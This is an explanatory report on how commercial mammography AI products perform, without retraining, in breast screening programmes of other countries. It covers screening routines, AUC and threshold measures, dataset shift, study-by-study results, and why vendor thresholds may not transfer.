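# How commercial mammography AI performs, without retraining, in screening programmes of other countries

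## What is being tested when a mammography AI is run on another country's screening data?

Breast screening programmes regularly X-ray the breasts of women who have no symptoms, to find cancers early, when treatment works better. These X-rays are called mammograms. Several companies now sell software that scores mammograms for signs of cancer. They build it by machine learning, using large collections of old mammograms with known outcomes. The women, X-ray machines and reading practices in a programme considering the software often differ from those represented in these collections. The usual check is external validation, in which researchers run the finished software on mammograms from a setting that played no part in building it and compare its output with what later happened to the women.

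Studies that run mammography AI on new data do not all test the same thing. Some use the software as the company delivered it, while others adjust it first. The data may come from another country, or only from another hospital or another make of X-ray machine. To understand these differences, a reader needs to know the screening routine that the software has to fit into.

### The routine of a screening programme

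The British National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for screening every three years. In England, it screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 9.0 cancers per 1,000, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026). A standard examination includes two images of each breast, one from above (the craniocaudal view) and one at a slant from the side (the mediolateral oblique view). Two readers assess every examination, and each decides whether to recall the woman. Cushnan, Young and colleagues (2023) report in *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool* that the second reader can see the first reader's opinion at some centres but not others. Disagreements go to arbitration, and some centres also send every proposed recall there.

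Recalled women have further tests, and most turn out not to have cancer; in Aberdeen about one recall in five leads to a diagnosis. Women who are not recalled wait for their next invitation, but a few of them have a cancer that the readers missed or that was not yet visible. If it causes symptoms before the next screen, it is an interval cancer. Cushnan and colleagues put interval cancers at about one in four of the cancers in the screened British population. A cancer found at the next screen is a next-round cancer. Both kinds matter when researchers judge an AI system, because a high score on the earlier mammogram may mean that the cancer could have been found sooner.

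Routine screening can differ considerably between countries. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) covers a Hungarian provider with four sites that invites women aged 45 to 65 every two years. Across three study periods, its double reading recalled 6.7% to 7.7% of women and found 12.8 to 14.9 cancers per 1,000. The Aberdeen service in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) recalled 4.5% and found 9.7 per 1,000. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), the figures for two London centres were 4.2% and 7.6 per 1,000, based on the original readers' opinions and arbitration redone by new readers.

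These figures describe single providers rather than whole countries, and invitation rules only roughly describe who is screened. The Hungarian sites also screen women who come uninvited, and in the last study period more than a quarter of those screened were over 65. Practice also varies within Britain. One London centre arbitrated only disagreements between readers, which came to 3.9% of examinations, while the other also arbitrated recalls that readers had agreed on, bringing its total to 11.3%.

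### From four images to a recommendation

Mia, from the London company Kheiron Medical Technologies, follows the usual steps. The software passes the four standard images through several convolutional neural networks, a type of image classifier that learns from examples which patterns to respond to. Each network produces its own estimate of malignancy, and the software combines these into one case score for the whole examination. If the score is at or above a threshold, the output is "recall"; otherwise it is "no recall". In version 3 of Mia, the score runs from 0 to 1.

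Other products score mammograms differently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes how Vara, which German screening sites use, scores each image and then combines those scores with the scores of the woman's earlier mammograms, if she has any. Transpara, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, scores an examination from 1 to 10. ProFound AI, from the American company iCAD, uses a scale of 0 to 100, according to a clearance summary copied by Innolitics. Lunit INSIGHT MMG, from South Korea, scores each breast, so researchers who need one score per woman have to combine the two, for instance by taking the higher.

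Before selling the software, the vendor trains it, which fixes its weights, the internal numbers that determine how it turns an image into a score. The vendor also specifies which machines the software supports and which examinations it should refuse, and supplies one or more thresholds. Mia comes with six. The US medical device regulator's clearance summary for Transpara 2.1.0 (FDA, 2024) reports three settings, at 70%, 80% and 97% specificity, which is the share of women without cancer whom the software leaves unflagged. At 97% specificity, Transpara detected 80.8% of the cancers on two-dimensional mammograms.

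A figure like "97% specificity" describes how the software performed at one threshold on one collection of mammograms, in this case a mix of screening and diagnostic examinations from clinics in seven EU countries and the United States. The software keeps the same threshold when it is used in another country, but testing is needed to find out whether its specificity is still 97% there.

Default settings may also suit a different use from the one a screening programme intends. The FDA's (2026) summary for Lunit INSIGHT MMG 1.1.10 gives a default threshold of 0.1, at which the software caught 82.4% of the cancers in a set of 2,412 American mammograms and flagged 18.5% of the cancer-free examinations. That would overwhelm a service that recalls 5% of women, but the FDA cleared the product as an aid for a physician who has already read the images and who makes the decision. DenseBreast-info's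 *Mammography AI Screening Tools, Comparative Tables* notes that AI can replace one of the readers in countries that require two. A score above the threshold then counts as a vote for recall, so the choice of threshold matters more.

A study's accuracy figures cover only the examinations that the software processed, and humans still have to read the rest. In Aberdeen, Mia did not process 1,260 examinations, about one in ten of those it received, because they fell outside its permitted use. In Hungary, about 2% of examinations had no result. Cushnan and colleagues recommend that future validations report unprocessed examinations in enough detail for a service to work out the effect on its workload.

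### Which countries are new to a system?

Whether a country is new to an AI depends on where the AI's training images came from, which makers disclose unevenly. Kheiron trained Mia on more than a million images from screening programmes in several countries, taken over more than ten years on machines from several manufacturers, but Ng and colleagues do not name the countries. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, an Australian study, reports that ScreenPoint trained Transpara 1.7.0 on over a million mammograms, but it does not name any countries either. For the later version 2.1.0, the FDA's summary gives the regions where the test images came from, but not the training images. It lists Hologic, GE, Philips, Siemens and Fujifilm as the supported makers of two-dimensional machines.

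Lunit's overview of its clinical studies describes research on 170,230 mammograms from five institutions in South Korea, the United States and the United Kingdom, taken on GE, Hologic and Siemens machines. However, the version that the FDA cleared in 2026 contains an updated model, and the clearance summary does not describe that model's training data. The training data is clearest for Google's system, which several NHS studies have tested. Warren and colleagues break down the women in that data by country, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the images by machine maker. A London test of Google's system is therefore not a test in a new country, even if none of the women tested were in the training data.

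Public information about training data is also scarce for radiology AI more broadly. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* surveyed radiology AI products on the European market and found that most had no public information about how the maker had collected the training data or whom the data represented.

A study can usually guarantee only that the software was not developed using images of the women it is tested on. Ng and colleagues state that none of their evaluation data were used to develop Mia, but it could still have been developed using images of other Hungarian women, or images taken elsewhere on the same models of X-ray machine. Cushnan and colleagues excluded women whose images the database had already shared with the vendor, because overlap between training and test data would make the software seem more accurate than it is.

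### The measures, worked through once

In this invented example, a programme screens 10,000 women, of whom 80 have cancer. That is 8 per 1,000, a little below the English detection rate. The AI gives each woman a case score, and the scores fall into three bands. The threshold is at the bottom of the high band, so the software flags all the women in that band and no others.

| Case score | Women with cancer | Women without cancer | All women |
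|---|---|---|---|
| High (at or above the threshold) | 64 | 496 | 560 |
| Middle | 10 | 1,984 | 1,994 |
| Low | 6 | 7,440 | 7,446 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

The 64 flagged women with cancer are true positives (TP), and the 496 flagged women without it are false positives (FP). The 16 women with cancer who scored below the threshold are false negatives (FN), and the 9,424 below it without cancer are true negatives (TN). N is the number of women screened.

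| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 64 ÷ 80 = 80% |
| Specificity | TN ÷ (TN + FP) | 9,424 ÷ 9,920 = 95% |
| Recall rate | (TP + FP) ÷ N | 560 ÷ 10,000 = 5.6% |
| Cancer detection rate | 1,000 × TP ÷ N | 6.4 per 1,000 |
| Positive predictive value | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 64 ÷ 560 = 11.4% |
| AUC | (pairs where the cancer scores higher + half the ties) ÷ all pairs | 725,648 ÷ 793,600 = 0.914 |

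The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) measures how well the scores rank women with cancer above women without it. Pairing each of the 80 women who have cancer with each of the 9,920 who do not gives 793,600 pairs. The woman with cancer is in the higher band in 677,536 of them, and the two women share a band in 96,224, which count as ties. The AUC is the first number plus half the second, divided by the total number of pairs, or about 0.91. Real scores are much finer than three bands, so ties are rarer. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means the scores carry no information about who has cancer.

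The AUC does not depend on the threshold. Lowering the threshold to the bottom of the middle band raises sensitivity to 92.5%, reduces specificity to 75%, and increases the number of women flagged from 560 to 2,554, but the AUC remains 0.914. The same number would be flagged at the original threshold if a new X-ray machine added the same amount to every woman's score, enough to lift the whole middle band over the threshold. The order of the women would not change, so neither would the AUC. In Aberdeen, a preset threshold failed while the ranking stayed useful. A good AUC from abroad is therefore weak evidence that a system is ready to use.

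Sensitivity also depends on which cancers are counted. Double reading with arbitration had a sensitivity of 48.0% in the London data and 94.1% in the final Hungarian period, largely because the two studies had different lengths of follow-up. In London, Warren and colleagues counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the screen, including interval and next-round cancers that the original readers had passed as normal. In Hungary, Ng and colleagues had between two and nine months of follow-up, too little to find most of those cancers. When only cancers found at the screen itself are counted, the London sensitivity is 92.6%.

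Detection rates for AI reading without a radiologist also need careful interpretation. If the software flags a mammogram and the woman is diagnosed with cancer two years later, a retrospective study counts the cancer as detected by the AI, even though nobody recalled her for further tests, which might have found nothing at the time.

### What "unchanged" can mean

A mammography AI can be tested in a new programme with both its weights and its threshold as the company delivered them. This kind of study comes closest to showing whether a hospital could install the product and start using it. The programme can also keep the weights but choose the threshold using its own mammograms, which is called threshold calibration. De Vries and colleagues evaluated Mia with threshold calibration. The vendor had used no Aberdeen data to build or train the model, but the operating points came from an earlier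 set of Aberdeen mammograms. The system counts as frozen in both arrangements because its ranking of the women cannot change. Retraining adjusts the weights on local images, which can change the ranking, so the result no longer describes the product that other programmes would buy.

Cushnan and colleagues used the first two arrangements in one study. They asked the vendor for the threshold it would recommend for clinical use, and for another that would match the average specificity of the second human reader in their database. The distinction was less clear at the Hungarian sites. They chose from Mia's preset thresholds rather than computing one from local data, but their choice depended on local experience. Before routine use, they moved to a stricter threshold because the readers could not cope with the number of flagged examinations.

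"The same system" also has to mean the same version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* notes that commercial mammography models receive regular software updates. These can change the information the software uses. Transpara 1.7.0, the version in the Australian study, could not compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, but version 2.1.0 can. Even the same version number may not guarantee identical software, since FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records a further clearance for Transpara 2.1.0 in August 2026, almost two years after the one described above.

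### What can be new about the data

Dataset shift means any difference between the data used to develop a system and the data it processes in use. Different kinds of shift have different consequences. Any of them can occur within one country, and moving a system to another country does not necessarily cause any of them.

The images an AI receives can differ between countries, because the same breast looks different on a machine with another detector, X-ray dose or image-processing program. They can also differ within a country. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* collected settings from 498 machines, most of those in the British screening programme, and found a range of processing versions, processing settings and dose levels, so "trained on British mammograms" does not describe a single kind of image. The audit did not run any AI on the images, so it does not show how much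 these differences affect an AI's scores.

The frequency of cancer can change while the mammograms of healthy and diseased breasts look the same. If the 10,000 women had 140 cancers instead of 80, with sensitivity still at 80% and specificity at 95%, the software would find 11.2 cancers per 1,000 instead of 6.4. Its positive predictive value would rise from 11.4% to 18.5%, although the software had not improved. Detection rates can also rise within one country. Routine screening in Aberdeen found 8.0 cancers per 1,000 in an earlier study and 9.7 in the later one, perhaps because the pandemic had lengthened the time between screens. De Vries and colleagues also consider two other explanations, ordinary variation in incidence and readers knowing that they were part of a study.

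A change in the relation between image and label is harder to notice. If both readers pass a mammogram with a faint density as normal and a cancer appears at that spot thirty months later, the 39-month rule of Cushnan and colleagues, which follows from the three-year British screening interval, makes that mammogram a cancer case that the AI should flag. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, a study of the programme in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen, searched the cancer registry for interval cancers within one year, so the same mammogram would count as normal under its rule.

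A new country usually brings several of these changes together, so it is hard to explain a poor result abroad or generalise from a good one. Studies within one country can separate the changes better. The Swiss study compared machines within a single programme. In the NHS, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from five services and then ran it in the background at 12 sites, where the scores had shifted enough that the threshold needed resetting. In Aberdeen, Mia flagged 13.0% of examinations in an earlier study and 14.6% in a later one, although both used the same hospital service and the same preset list of operating points, tuned on that service's own earlier mammograms. De Vries and colleagues could not say whether the difference was due to chance or to an update to the X-ray machine's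 software.

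## How well do the systems tell cancers from normal mammograms in countries they were not trained on?

If software gives women with and without cancer much the same scores, no threshold can separate them. In Denmark, Norway and British Columbia, commercial systems used without retraining told cancers from normal mammograms with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.93. In Western Australia, another product reached only 0.83 and did much worse than the radiologists there. Much of the remaining evidence comes from smaller studies or from countries that may have supplied some of the training data.

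### The first tests, in 2020

McKinney and colleagues (2020), in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google research model on mammograms from the United Kingdom and the United States. The main version of the model was trained on mammograms from both countries. On the American set, which was enriched with more cancers than routine screening would produce, the model's false-positive rate was 5.7 percentage points lower than that of the radiologists' original decisions, and its false-negative rate was 9.4 points lower.

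The researchers then trained a version on British data alone and ran it on the same American test set. Its advantage over the radiologists shrank to 3.5 and 8.1 points. Few later studies make this comparison so directly, with the same test women and only the training data changed. Including American training data added only a point or two, so most of the model's ability transferred without it. However, the model was compared with a single radiologist's reading, as is usual in American practice, and it was not commercially available.

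*External Evaluation of 3 Commercial Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Independent Assessment* (Salim, Wåhlin and colleagues, 2020) tested three products on the same group of women, screened at a Stockholm hospital between 2008 and 2015. The group included 739 women with a cancer diagnosed at the screen or within 12 months, and 8,066 randomly chosen women who stayed free of cancer for two years. The products' AUCs were 0.956, 0.922 and 0.920. The study set each product's threshold so that its specificity equalled the first readers' average of 96.6%. At these thresholds, the best product had a sensitivity of 81.9%, above both the first readers (77.4%) and the second readers (80.1%). The other two reached 67.0% and 67.4%, about ten points below the first readers.

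All three products scored the same women's mammograms, and the researchers applied the same reference standard and specificity to each, so the spread in results comes from the software and not from the Swedish setting. The best and weakest products differed by less than 0.04 in AUC, but the best flagged about 110 more of the 739 women with cancer. AUC averages over every possible specificity, including many that no screening programme would accept, so products with similar AUCs can perform very differently at the specificity a programme uses. Only one of the three products matched the radiologists.

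The reason for the spread is harder to establish because Salim and colleagues labelled the products AI-1, AI-2 and AI-3 without naming the vendors. So readers can't check whether the best one was trained on images similar to Stockholm's, or on any Swedish images.

### Whole screening populations

The Stockholm sample had one woman with cancer for every eleven without. Later studies ran the software on the mammograms of nearly everyone a programme had screened. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues, 2023) used 249,402 examinations of 149,495 women in the Region of Southern Denmark, all taken between 2014 and 2018 on one model of Siemens machine. Registries supplied the outcomes, which included 1,475 screen-detected cancers (those diagnosed after the radiologists recalled the woman) and 558 interval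 cancers within 24 months. None of the mammograms had been used to develop the software, Lunit INSIGHT MMG 1.1.7.1, and Lunit does not name Denmark among the source countries for its research.

Lunit's product gives a score from 0 to 100 but no verdict, so the researchers set a threshold of 80.99 to match the first readers' specificity of 97.7%. At that threshold, sensitivity was 62.6% for the software and 63.5% for the first readers, a difference well within what chance could produce. *Artificial intelligence in mammography* (Castelo Branco, Franco and colleagues, 2024), a review of 30 external validations, lists the AUC as 0.914.

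First readers are a modest standard for comparison, though. In Southern Denmark, radiologists with less than five years' experience did more than half of the first readings, while radiologists with ten years or more did most of the second readings. Second readers reached a sensitivity of 67.8%, and double reading with arbitration reached 74.0%, with slightly better specificity. The software matched the first readers, whose role Danish health authorities were considering it for, but it did not match double reading with arbitration.

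In the largest of these studies, *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran Vara 2.8 on 1,017,208 examinations performed at ten Norwegian breast centres between 2004 and 2021 on machines from Siemens, Hologic, GE and Philips. The women had 5,977 screen-detected cancers and 1,812 interval cancers within 24 months. Vara produces two scores, one for clearing normal examinations and one for picking out suspicious ones, and the AUC was 0.92 with either.

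Hovda and colleagues ranked examinations by AI score and counted the cancers among the highest and lowest scores, rather than using a vendor threshold. The 3% of examinations with the highest scores contained 81.5% of the screen-detected cancers and 19.0% of the interval cancers, or 67.0% of the two combined. The 70% with the lowest scores contained 1.8% of the screen-detected cancers and 34.5% of the interval cancers. Hovda and colleagues do not report the accuracy of single readers. Double reading had recalled 3.2% of the women and found 76.7% of the cancers, if every interval cancer counts as a miss.

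Denmark and Norway both invite women aged 50 to 69 every two years, and both studies tested a product on a whole population and counted cancers for 24 months, so their results can be roughly compared. At the lower of two thresholds that the Danish team tried, Lunit's software flagged 3.0% of examinations and 63.6% of the cancers. Vara's software flagged 67.0% of the cancers in Norway. But interval cancers, which are harder to flag, made up 27% of the Danish cancers and 23% of the Norwegian ones. If the Norwegian share had been the same as the Danish one, Vara's figure would have been about 64%, less than a percentage point from Lunit's. That gap is much smaller than the fifteen points between the Stockholm products, but two good results are not enough to show that the market as a whole has converged.

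Western Australia is the exception. *Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening* (2023) reports a commercial system's results on 108,970 consecutive mammograms from the state's programme, with interval cancers taken from registries. The system probably came from DeepHealth, an American company, since the study's protocol, *Artificial intelligence (AI) to enhance breast cancer screening* (Marinovich, Wylie and colleagues, 2022), lists a DeepHealth employee among its authors. At a threshold fixed beforehand, the system's sensitivity was 67%, close to the radiologists' 68%. Its specificity was 81%, compared with their 97%, so it would have flagged 19 of every 100 women without cancer, while the radiologists flagged 3.

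A stricter threshold would have reduced the false alarms but missed more cancers, and the software was not finding enough cancers to make that acceptable. It was worse than the radiologists at ranking mammograms with cancer above normal ones, as its AUC of 0.83, against their 0.93, also indicates. In Denmark, at a sensitivity only three percentage points lower, Lunit's software flagged 2.5 of every 100 women without cancer. The difference could come from the product, the mammography machines or the women screened, and one study of one product cannot separate these explanations.

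This weaker ranking did less harm than one might expect when the software worked alongside radiologists. The Australian researchers simulated a programme in which the software replaced one of the two readers and a radiologist settled disagreements. The recall rate fell slightly, from 3.38% to 3.14%, because arbitration removed most of the false alarms. The cancer detection rate fell from 6.97 to 6.37 per 1,000 women screened, or six fewer cancers detected per 10,000. Radiologists did 41% fewer readings.

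*External Testing of a Commercial AI Algorithm for Breast Cancer Detection* (Graham-Knight, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 136,700 women screened in British Columbia between February 2019 and January 2020. An earlier conference abstract on the same women, *Detailed External Validation of A Commercial AI Algorithm for Breast Cancer Detection* (Sam, 2022), identifies the software as Lunit's, version 1.1.2.0. With one year of follow-up, the software's AUC was 0.93 and its sensitivity was 89.4%, against 92.6% for the radiologists. With two years of follow-up, sensitivity was similar, at 84.3% for the software and 83.5% for the radiologists, because the extra year added cancers that the radiologists had passed as normal, some of which the software had given a high score.

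### Different cancers from the ones radiologists find

The same pattern appears in every study that separates screen-detected cancers from interval cancers. In Denmark, at matched specificity, the software flagged 1,156 of the 1,475 screen-detected cancers and the first readers flagged 1,252. Of the 558 interval cancers, the software flagged 117 and the first readers 39. Their totals were nearly equal, but software and reader disagreed on 23% of all the cancers. The software did worse on invasive tumours of up to 10 millimetres, flagging 61% of them against the readers' 69%. It did better on those between 21 and 50 millimetres (56% against 46%), entirely because it flagged more of the interval cancers.

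Part of the pattern is an artefact of how the cancers are classified. A cancer counts as screen-detected only if the programme's own readers recalled the woman, so the software can match double reading on these cancers but can't beat it. Interval cancers are mostly ones that double reading missed, so the readers' sensitivity for them is near zero. Any independent second reader with some skill, human or machine, would therefore appear worse than double reading on screen-detected cancers and better on interval cancers.

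Some of the losses are still real. In Norway, 107 screen-detected cancers were among the 70% of examinations that Vara ranked lowest. Both radiologists had independently scored 12 of these cancers at least 3 out of 5, meaning intermediate suspicion or higher. Hovda and colleagues think the software should most likely have scored these 12 higher. A programme that let the software clear that 70% without a human reader would have missed cancers that both radiologists had flagged.

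The gains are also smaller than they first appear. Vara's top 1% in Norway included 147 women who later had an interval cancer. In 51 of these cases at least one radiologist had already marked the examination for discussion, and 21 of the women had been through further tests that found no cancer. Only the software had flagged the other 96. A high score for the whole examination also does not show that the software reacted to the right spot. Hovda and colleagues cite an earlier study of Vara that checked this. At 99% specificity, the software flagged 113 missed cancers and marked the correct location in 103 of them. That is reassuring about location, but the 103 were only about 4% of the 2,396 interval cancers.

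The interval cancers that Vara flagged were less often aggressive than those it scored low. Among invasive interval cancers in Vara's top 3%, a quarter were grade 3, the fastest-growing grade, and 7% were triple-negative, a type with fewer treatment options. Among those in the lowest 70%, the shares were 39% and 19%, probably because many fast-growing cancers were too small to see, or absent, when the woman was screened.

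A Swedish study of 31,394 people, summarised in RSNA's *AI Could Provide ‘Early Alert’ for Breast Cancer 6 Years in Advance* (2026), tested three commercial systems at 90% specificity on earlier mammograms of women who later had cancer. At best, a system flagged 39.3% of these women two years before diagnosis and 19.7% six years before. At 90% specificity, the software also flags one in ten women who stay healthy, so the six-year figure is about twice what chance would give. These early images contain some signal, but for most women it would be a poor reason for a recall.

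A software update does not necessarily help the AI flag more interval cancers. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran Transpara 1.7 and 2.1 on the same 117,709 examinations from two centres in central Norway. The AUC rose from 0.908 to 0.928. The newer version gave its top score of 10 to 689 of the 737 screen-detected cancers, up from 642. It gave a 10 to 89 of the 200 interval cancers, compared with 90 for the older version, as 23 cancers moved into the top score and 24 dropped out. It also gave a 10 to 963 of the 3,071 women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, up from 774. The newer version agreed with the human readers more often, both when they had been right and when they had been wrong, but did not find more of the cancers they had missed. For a programme that wants the software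 to catch what its readers miss, the improvement is therefore smaller than the AUC suggests.

Accuracy also varies with the appearance of the breast and the tumour. Radiologists sort breasts into four density categories, from A (mostly fat) to D (extremely dense), and dense tissue can hide a tumour because both look white on a mammogram. In British Columbia the AUC was 0.96 in category A, 0.94 in B, 0.93 in C and 0.84 in D. It was higher for mammograms with architectural distortion, where tissue looks pulled out of shape (0.96, against 0.92 without it), and lower for those with calcifications, small specks of calcium that can be harmless or an early sign of cancer (0.87, against 0.92 without them). Radiologists also find dense breasts harder to read, so the drop in category D does not by itself show that the software did worse relative to them.

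Difficulty with calcifications may be specific to the product. In Norway, among invasive screen-detected cancers whose appearance the radiologists had recorded, the highest 3% of Vara's scores included 88% of cancers visible only as calcifications. They also included 88% of spiculated masses, which have the spiky outline typical of cancer, and about 71% of masses without that outline. These percentages and the Canadian AUCs measure different things, since an AUC also falls when harmless calcifications get high scores. Still, a programme could not have predicted Vara's weaknesses from Lunit's.

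### Beyond northern Europe, Canada and Western Australia

For most of the world there is much less evidence. *Evaluation of the Applicability of an Overseas-Trained Artificial Intelligence System* (Makita, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) tested Lunit INSIGHT MMG 1.1.7.2, which Lunit had trained outside Japan, on mammograms of 338 patients of a Tokyo university hospital, about two thirds of them from GE machines. The AUC per breast was 0.897. At a threshold of 10, the sensitivity was 79% and the specificity 90%. The result is encouraging because nearly two thirds of the patients had dense breasts, and one might expect the software to perform worse in such a population.

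However, this result comes from a selected set of cases, not from screening: 119 patients with cancer, 95 with benign lesions and 124 whose mammograms had looked entirely normal in both 2019 and 2021. Requiring normal mammograms in both years removed the ambiguous images that cause many false alarms in practice, although the benign group added some back. Makita and colleagues describe the software's performance as comparable to that of expert radiologists, but the two radiologists who set the standard had access to the pathology results and MRI findings. In a separate part of the study, 13 doctors read 40 of the cases with and without the software's help, and their average AUC was almost the same (0.756 and 0.750).

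The software did worse in an earlier Japanese test. According to Castelo Branco and colleagues, it had an AUC of 0.706 in a 2020 study of 310 mammograms, compared with 0.816 for the radiologists. Products have changed a lot since then, but the two samples differ too much to say how much of the improvement is due to the software.

The review also covers a Turkish study of 22,621 mammograms, the largest it lists from the Middle East. The software had an AUC of 0.853 and a sensitivity of 72.8% at 88.3% specificity. The radiologists' sensitivity was 67.3%, but the review doesn't give their specificity, so the software may have found more cancers simply by flagging more women. That trade-off appears in a South Korean study of 6,499 mammograms, where the software had higher sensitivity than the radiologists (82.1% against 67.9%) but lower specificity (90.3% against 96.9%). The review's tables give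 the country of each test but not the product or where its training data came from. Several vendors are Korean or Chinese, so some of the Asian tests may have used software trained in the same country.

None of the 30 studies in the review, whose search ended in April 2024, used mammograms from Latin America or Africa. The review therefore gives programmes in those regions only results from populations and equipment unlike their own.

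Australia has more evidence, but its quality is uneven. For the Melbourne study of first-time screens, *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, the review lists a sensitivity of 94% for the software and 95% to 100% for the radiologists, with specificities of 90% and 91%. A human sensitivity of up to 100% suggests that these figures leave out cancers found later. Lunit (2026) says a retrospective analysis of 650,000 mammograms in New South Wales confirmed that AI-assisted reading was at least equivalent to the usual protocol. This is the vendor's own summary, and the full results, including interval cancers, have not yet been published.

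Several large European tests may have used mammograms from countries where the software was trained. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023) tested Mia on 275,900 British and Hungarian mammograms, and its undisclosed training countries may include both. Castelo Branco and colleagues list sensitivities of 72% to 85% for the software and about 89% for single readers, and the software's specificity was also lower. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's system, which was trained on mammograms from British women, found more cancers than the first reader, at a somewhat higher recall rate. The British results are not clearly better than the Danish and Norwegian ones, which suggests that training on mammograms from the same country is not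 decisive. This evidence is weak because the products and follow-up differed.

### Why the AUCs cannot be ranked

A reader with all these numbers in hand will want to put them in order. The trouble is that an AUC depends on which cancers the researchers counted, and this can be worked out exactly. When researchers pair screen-detected and interval cancers with the same normal examinations, the combined AUC is a weighted average of the two separate ones:

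AUC (all cancers) = share screen-detected × AUC (screen-detected) + share interval × AUC (interval)

A system's AUC depends partly on how many interval cancers a study includes, because these are harder to tell from normal mammograms than screen-detected cancers. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection* reports that Lunit's software, on Norwegian mammograms from Siemens machines, had an AUC of 0.97 for screen-detected cancers, 0.78 for interval cancers and 0.93 for both together. Vara's AUC in Norway was 0.974 for screen-detected cancers and 0.921 for both together, which implies about 0.75 for interval cancers. With the Danish proportion of interval cancers, Vara's combined AUC would be about 0.91, practically the same as Lunit's in Denmark. A programme that links its data to a good cancer registry will tend to report a lower AUC than one that does not,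 because it identifies more of its interval cancers.

AUCs can also vary more within a country than between countries. Across the ten Norwegian centres, Vara's AUC for both kinds of cancer ranged from 0.896 to 0.937. The AUCs for Denmark (0.914), Norway (0.92) and British Columbia (0.93) all fall within that range, so their order is weak evidence of which country suits the software best. Scoring each breast separately, as Makita and colleagues did, also changes the AUC.

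Comparing the software's AUC with the radiologists' can mislead, because the software gives a fine-grained score, whereas a recall decision is a yes or a no. The AUC of a yes-or-no decision is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Danish double reading, with a sensitivity of 74.0% and a specificity of 97.8%, therefore gets 0.859, which the review lists next to 0.914 for the software. The software's AUC is clearly higher, but at practically the same specificity it flagged 11 percentage points fewer of the cancers than double reading found. In Sam's abstract, the AUC of Lunit's software in British Columbia fell from 0.938 to 0.846 when the researchers reduced its score to a yes or no at a threshold of 10, while the radiologists had 0.937. In Western Australia, the radiologists' sensitivity of 68% and specificity of 97% would average only 0.825, so their AUC of 0.93 must be based on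 something other than that one decision.

It is safer to compare results using sensitivity at a stated specificity, against a stated kind of reader. The table gives this comparison where the studies allow it, with sensitivity listed before specificity. "Follow-up" is the period after the screen in which a diagnosed cancer was still counted. The last column shows whether the training data may have included mammograms from the test country.

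| Study | Setting | System | Follow-up | AI threshold | AI result | Radiologists | Test country in training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salim and colleagues | Sweden; 8,805 women, 739 cancers | Three unnamed products | 12 months | Matched to first readers' specificity | AUC 0.956, 0.922, 0.920; 81.9%, 67.0%, 67.4% at 96.6% | First reader 77.4%, second reader 80.1% | Unknown |
| Kühl and colleagues | Denmark; 249,402 examinations, 2,033 cancers; Siemens | Lunit 1.1.7.1 | 24 months | Matched to first readers' specificity | AUC 0.914; 62.6% / 97.7% | First reader 63.5% / 97.7%; double reading 74.0% / 97.8% | Probably not |
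| *Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening* | Western Australia; 108,970 examinations | Probably DeepHealth | Includes interval cancers | Fixed beforehand | AUC 0.83; 67% / 81% | AUC 0.93; 68% / 97% | Unknown |
| Graham-Knight and colleagues | British Columbia; 136,700 women | Lunit (1.1.2.0 in the earlier abstract) | 1 year | 10 in the earlier abstract | AUC 0.93; sensitivity 89.4% | Sensitivity 92.6% | Probably not |
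| Hovda and colleagues | Norway; 1,017,208 examinations, 7,789 cancers; four makers | Vara 2.8 | 24 months | Highest 3% of scores | AUC 0.92; sensitivity 67.0% | Double reading: sensitivity 76.7%, recall rate 3.2% | Unknown |
| Larsen and colleagues | Norway; 117,709 examinations, 937 cancers; Siemens | Transpara 1.7 and 2.1 | 24 months | Score of 10 (about 10% of examinations) | AUC 0.908 and 0.928; sensitivity 78% and 83% | Double reading: sensitivity 79% | Unknown |
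| Makita and colleagues | Japan; 338 hospital patients, enriched; mostly GE | Lunit 1.1.7.2 | Two years for normal cases | 10 | AUC 0.897 per breast; 79% / 90% | No independent comparison | No |
| Turkish study in Castelo Branco and colleagues | Türkiye; 22,621 examinations | – | – | – | AUC 0.853; 72.8% / 88.3% | Sensitivity 67.3% | Unknown |
| Sharma and colleagues | United Kingdom and Hungary; 275,900 examinations; several makers | Mia | – | – | 72–85% / 89–96% | Single readers about 89% / 95–98% | Possibly |

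## Does the vendor's recall threshold carry over?

The Danish and Norwegian comparisons with radiologists used thresholds that the researchers chose after they had the scores. A programme that installs the software has to start with a threshold that the vendor chose using other women's mammograms. That threshold sometimes works in a new place, but in Aberdeen it would have led to the recall of nearly half of all screened women. This was despite the software ranking their mammograms well and probably not being in a new country.

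### How a good ranking can go with a useless threshold

Shifting every score by the same amount changes the recall rate but not the AUC, as in the invented programme of 10,000 women. An example with finer scores better shows how large the effect can be.

Suppose that the scores of women without cancer follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, written N(0,1). The scores of women with cancer follow the same curve moved 2.33 to the right, N(2.33,1). For one randomly chosen woman from each group, the difference between the two scores has a mean of 2.33 and a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

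AUC = Φ(2.33 ÷ √2) ≈ 0.95

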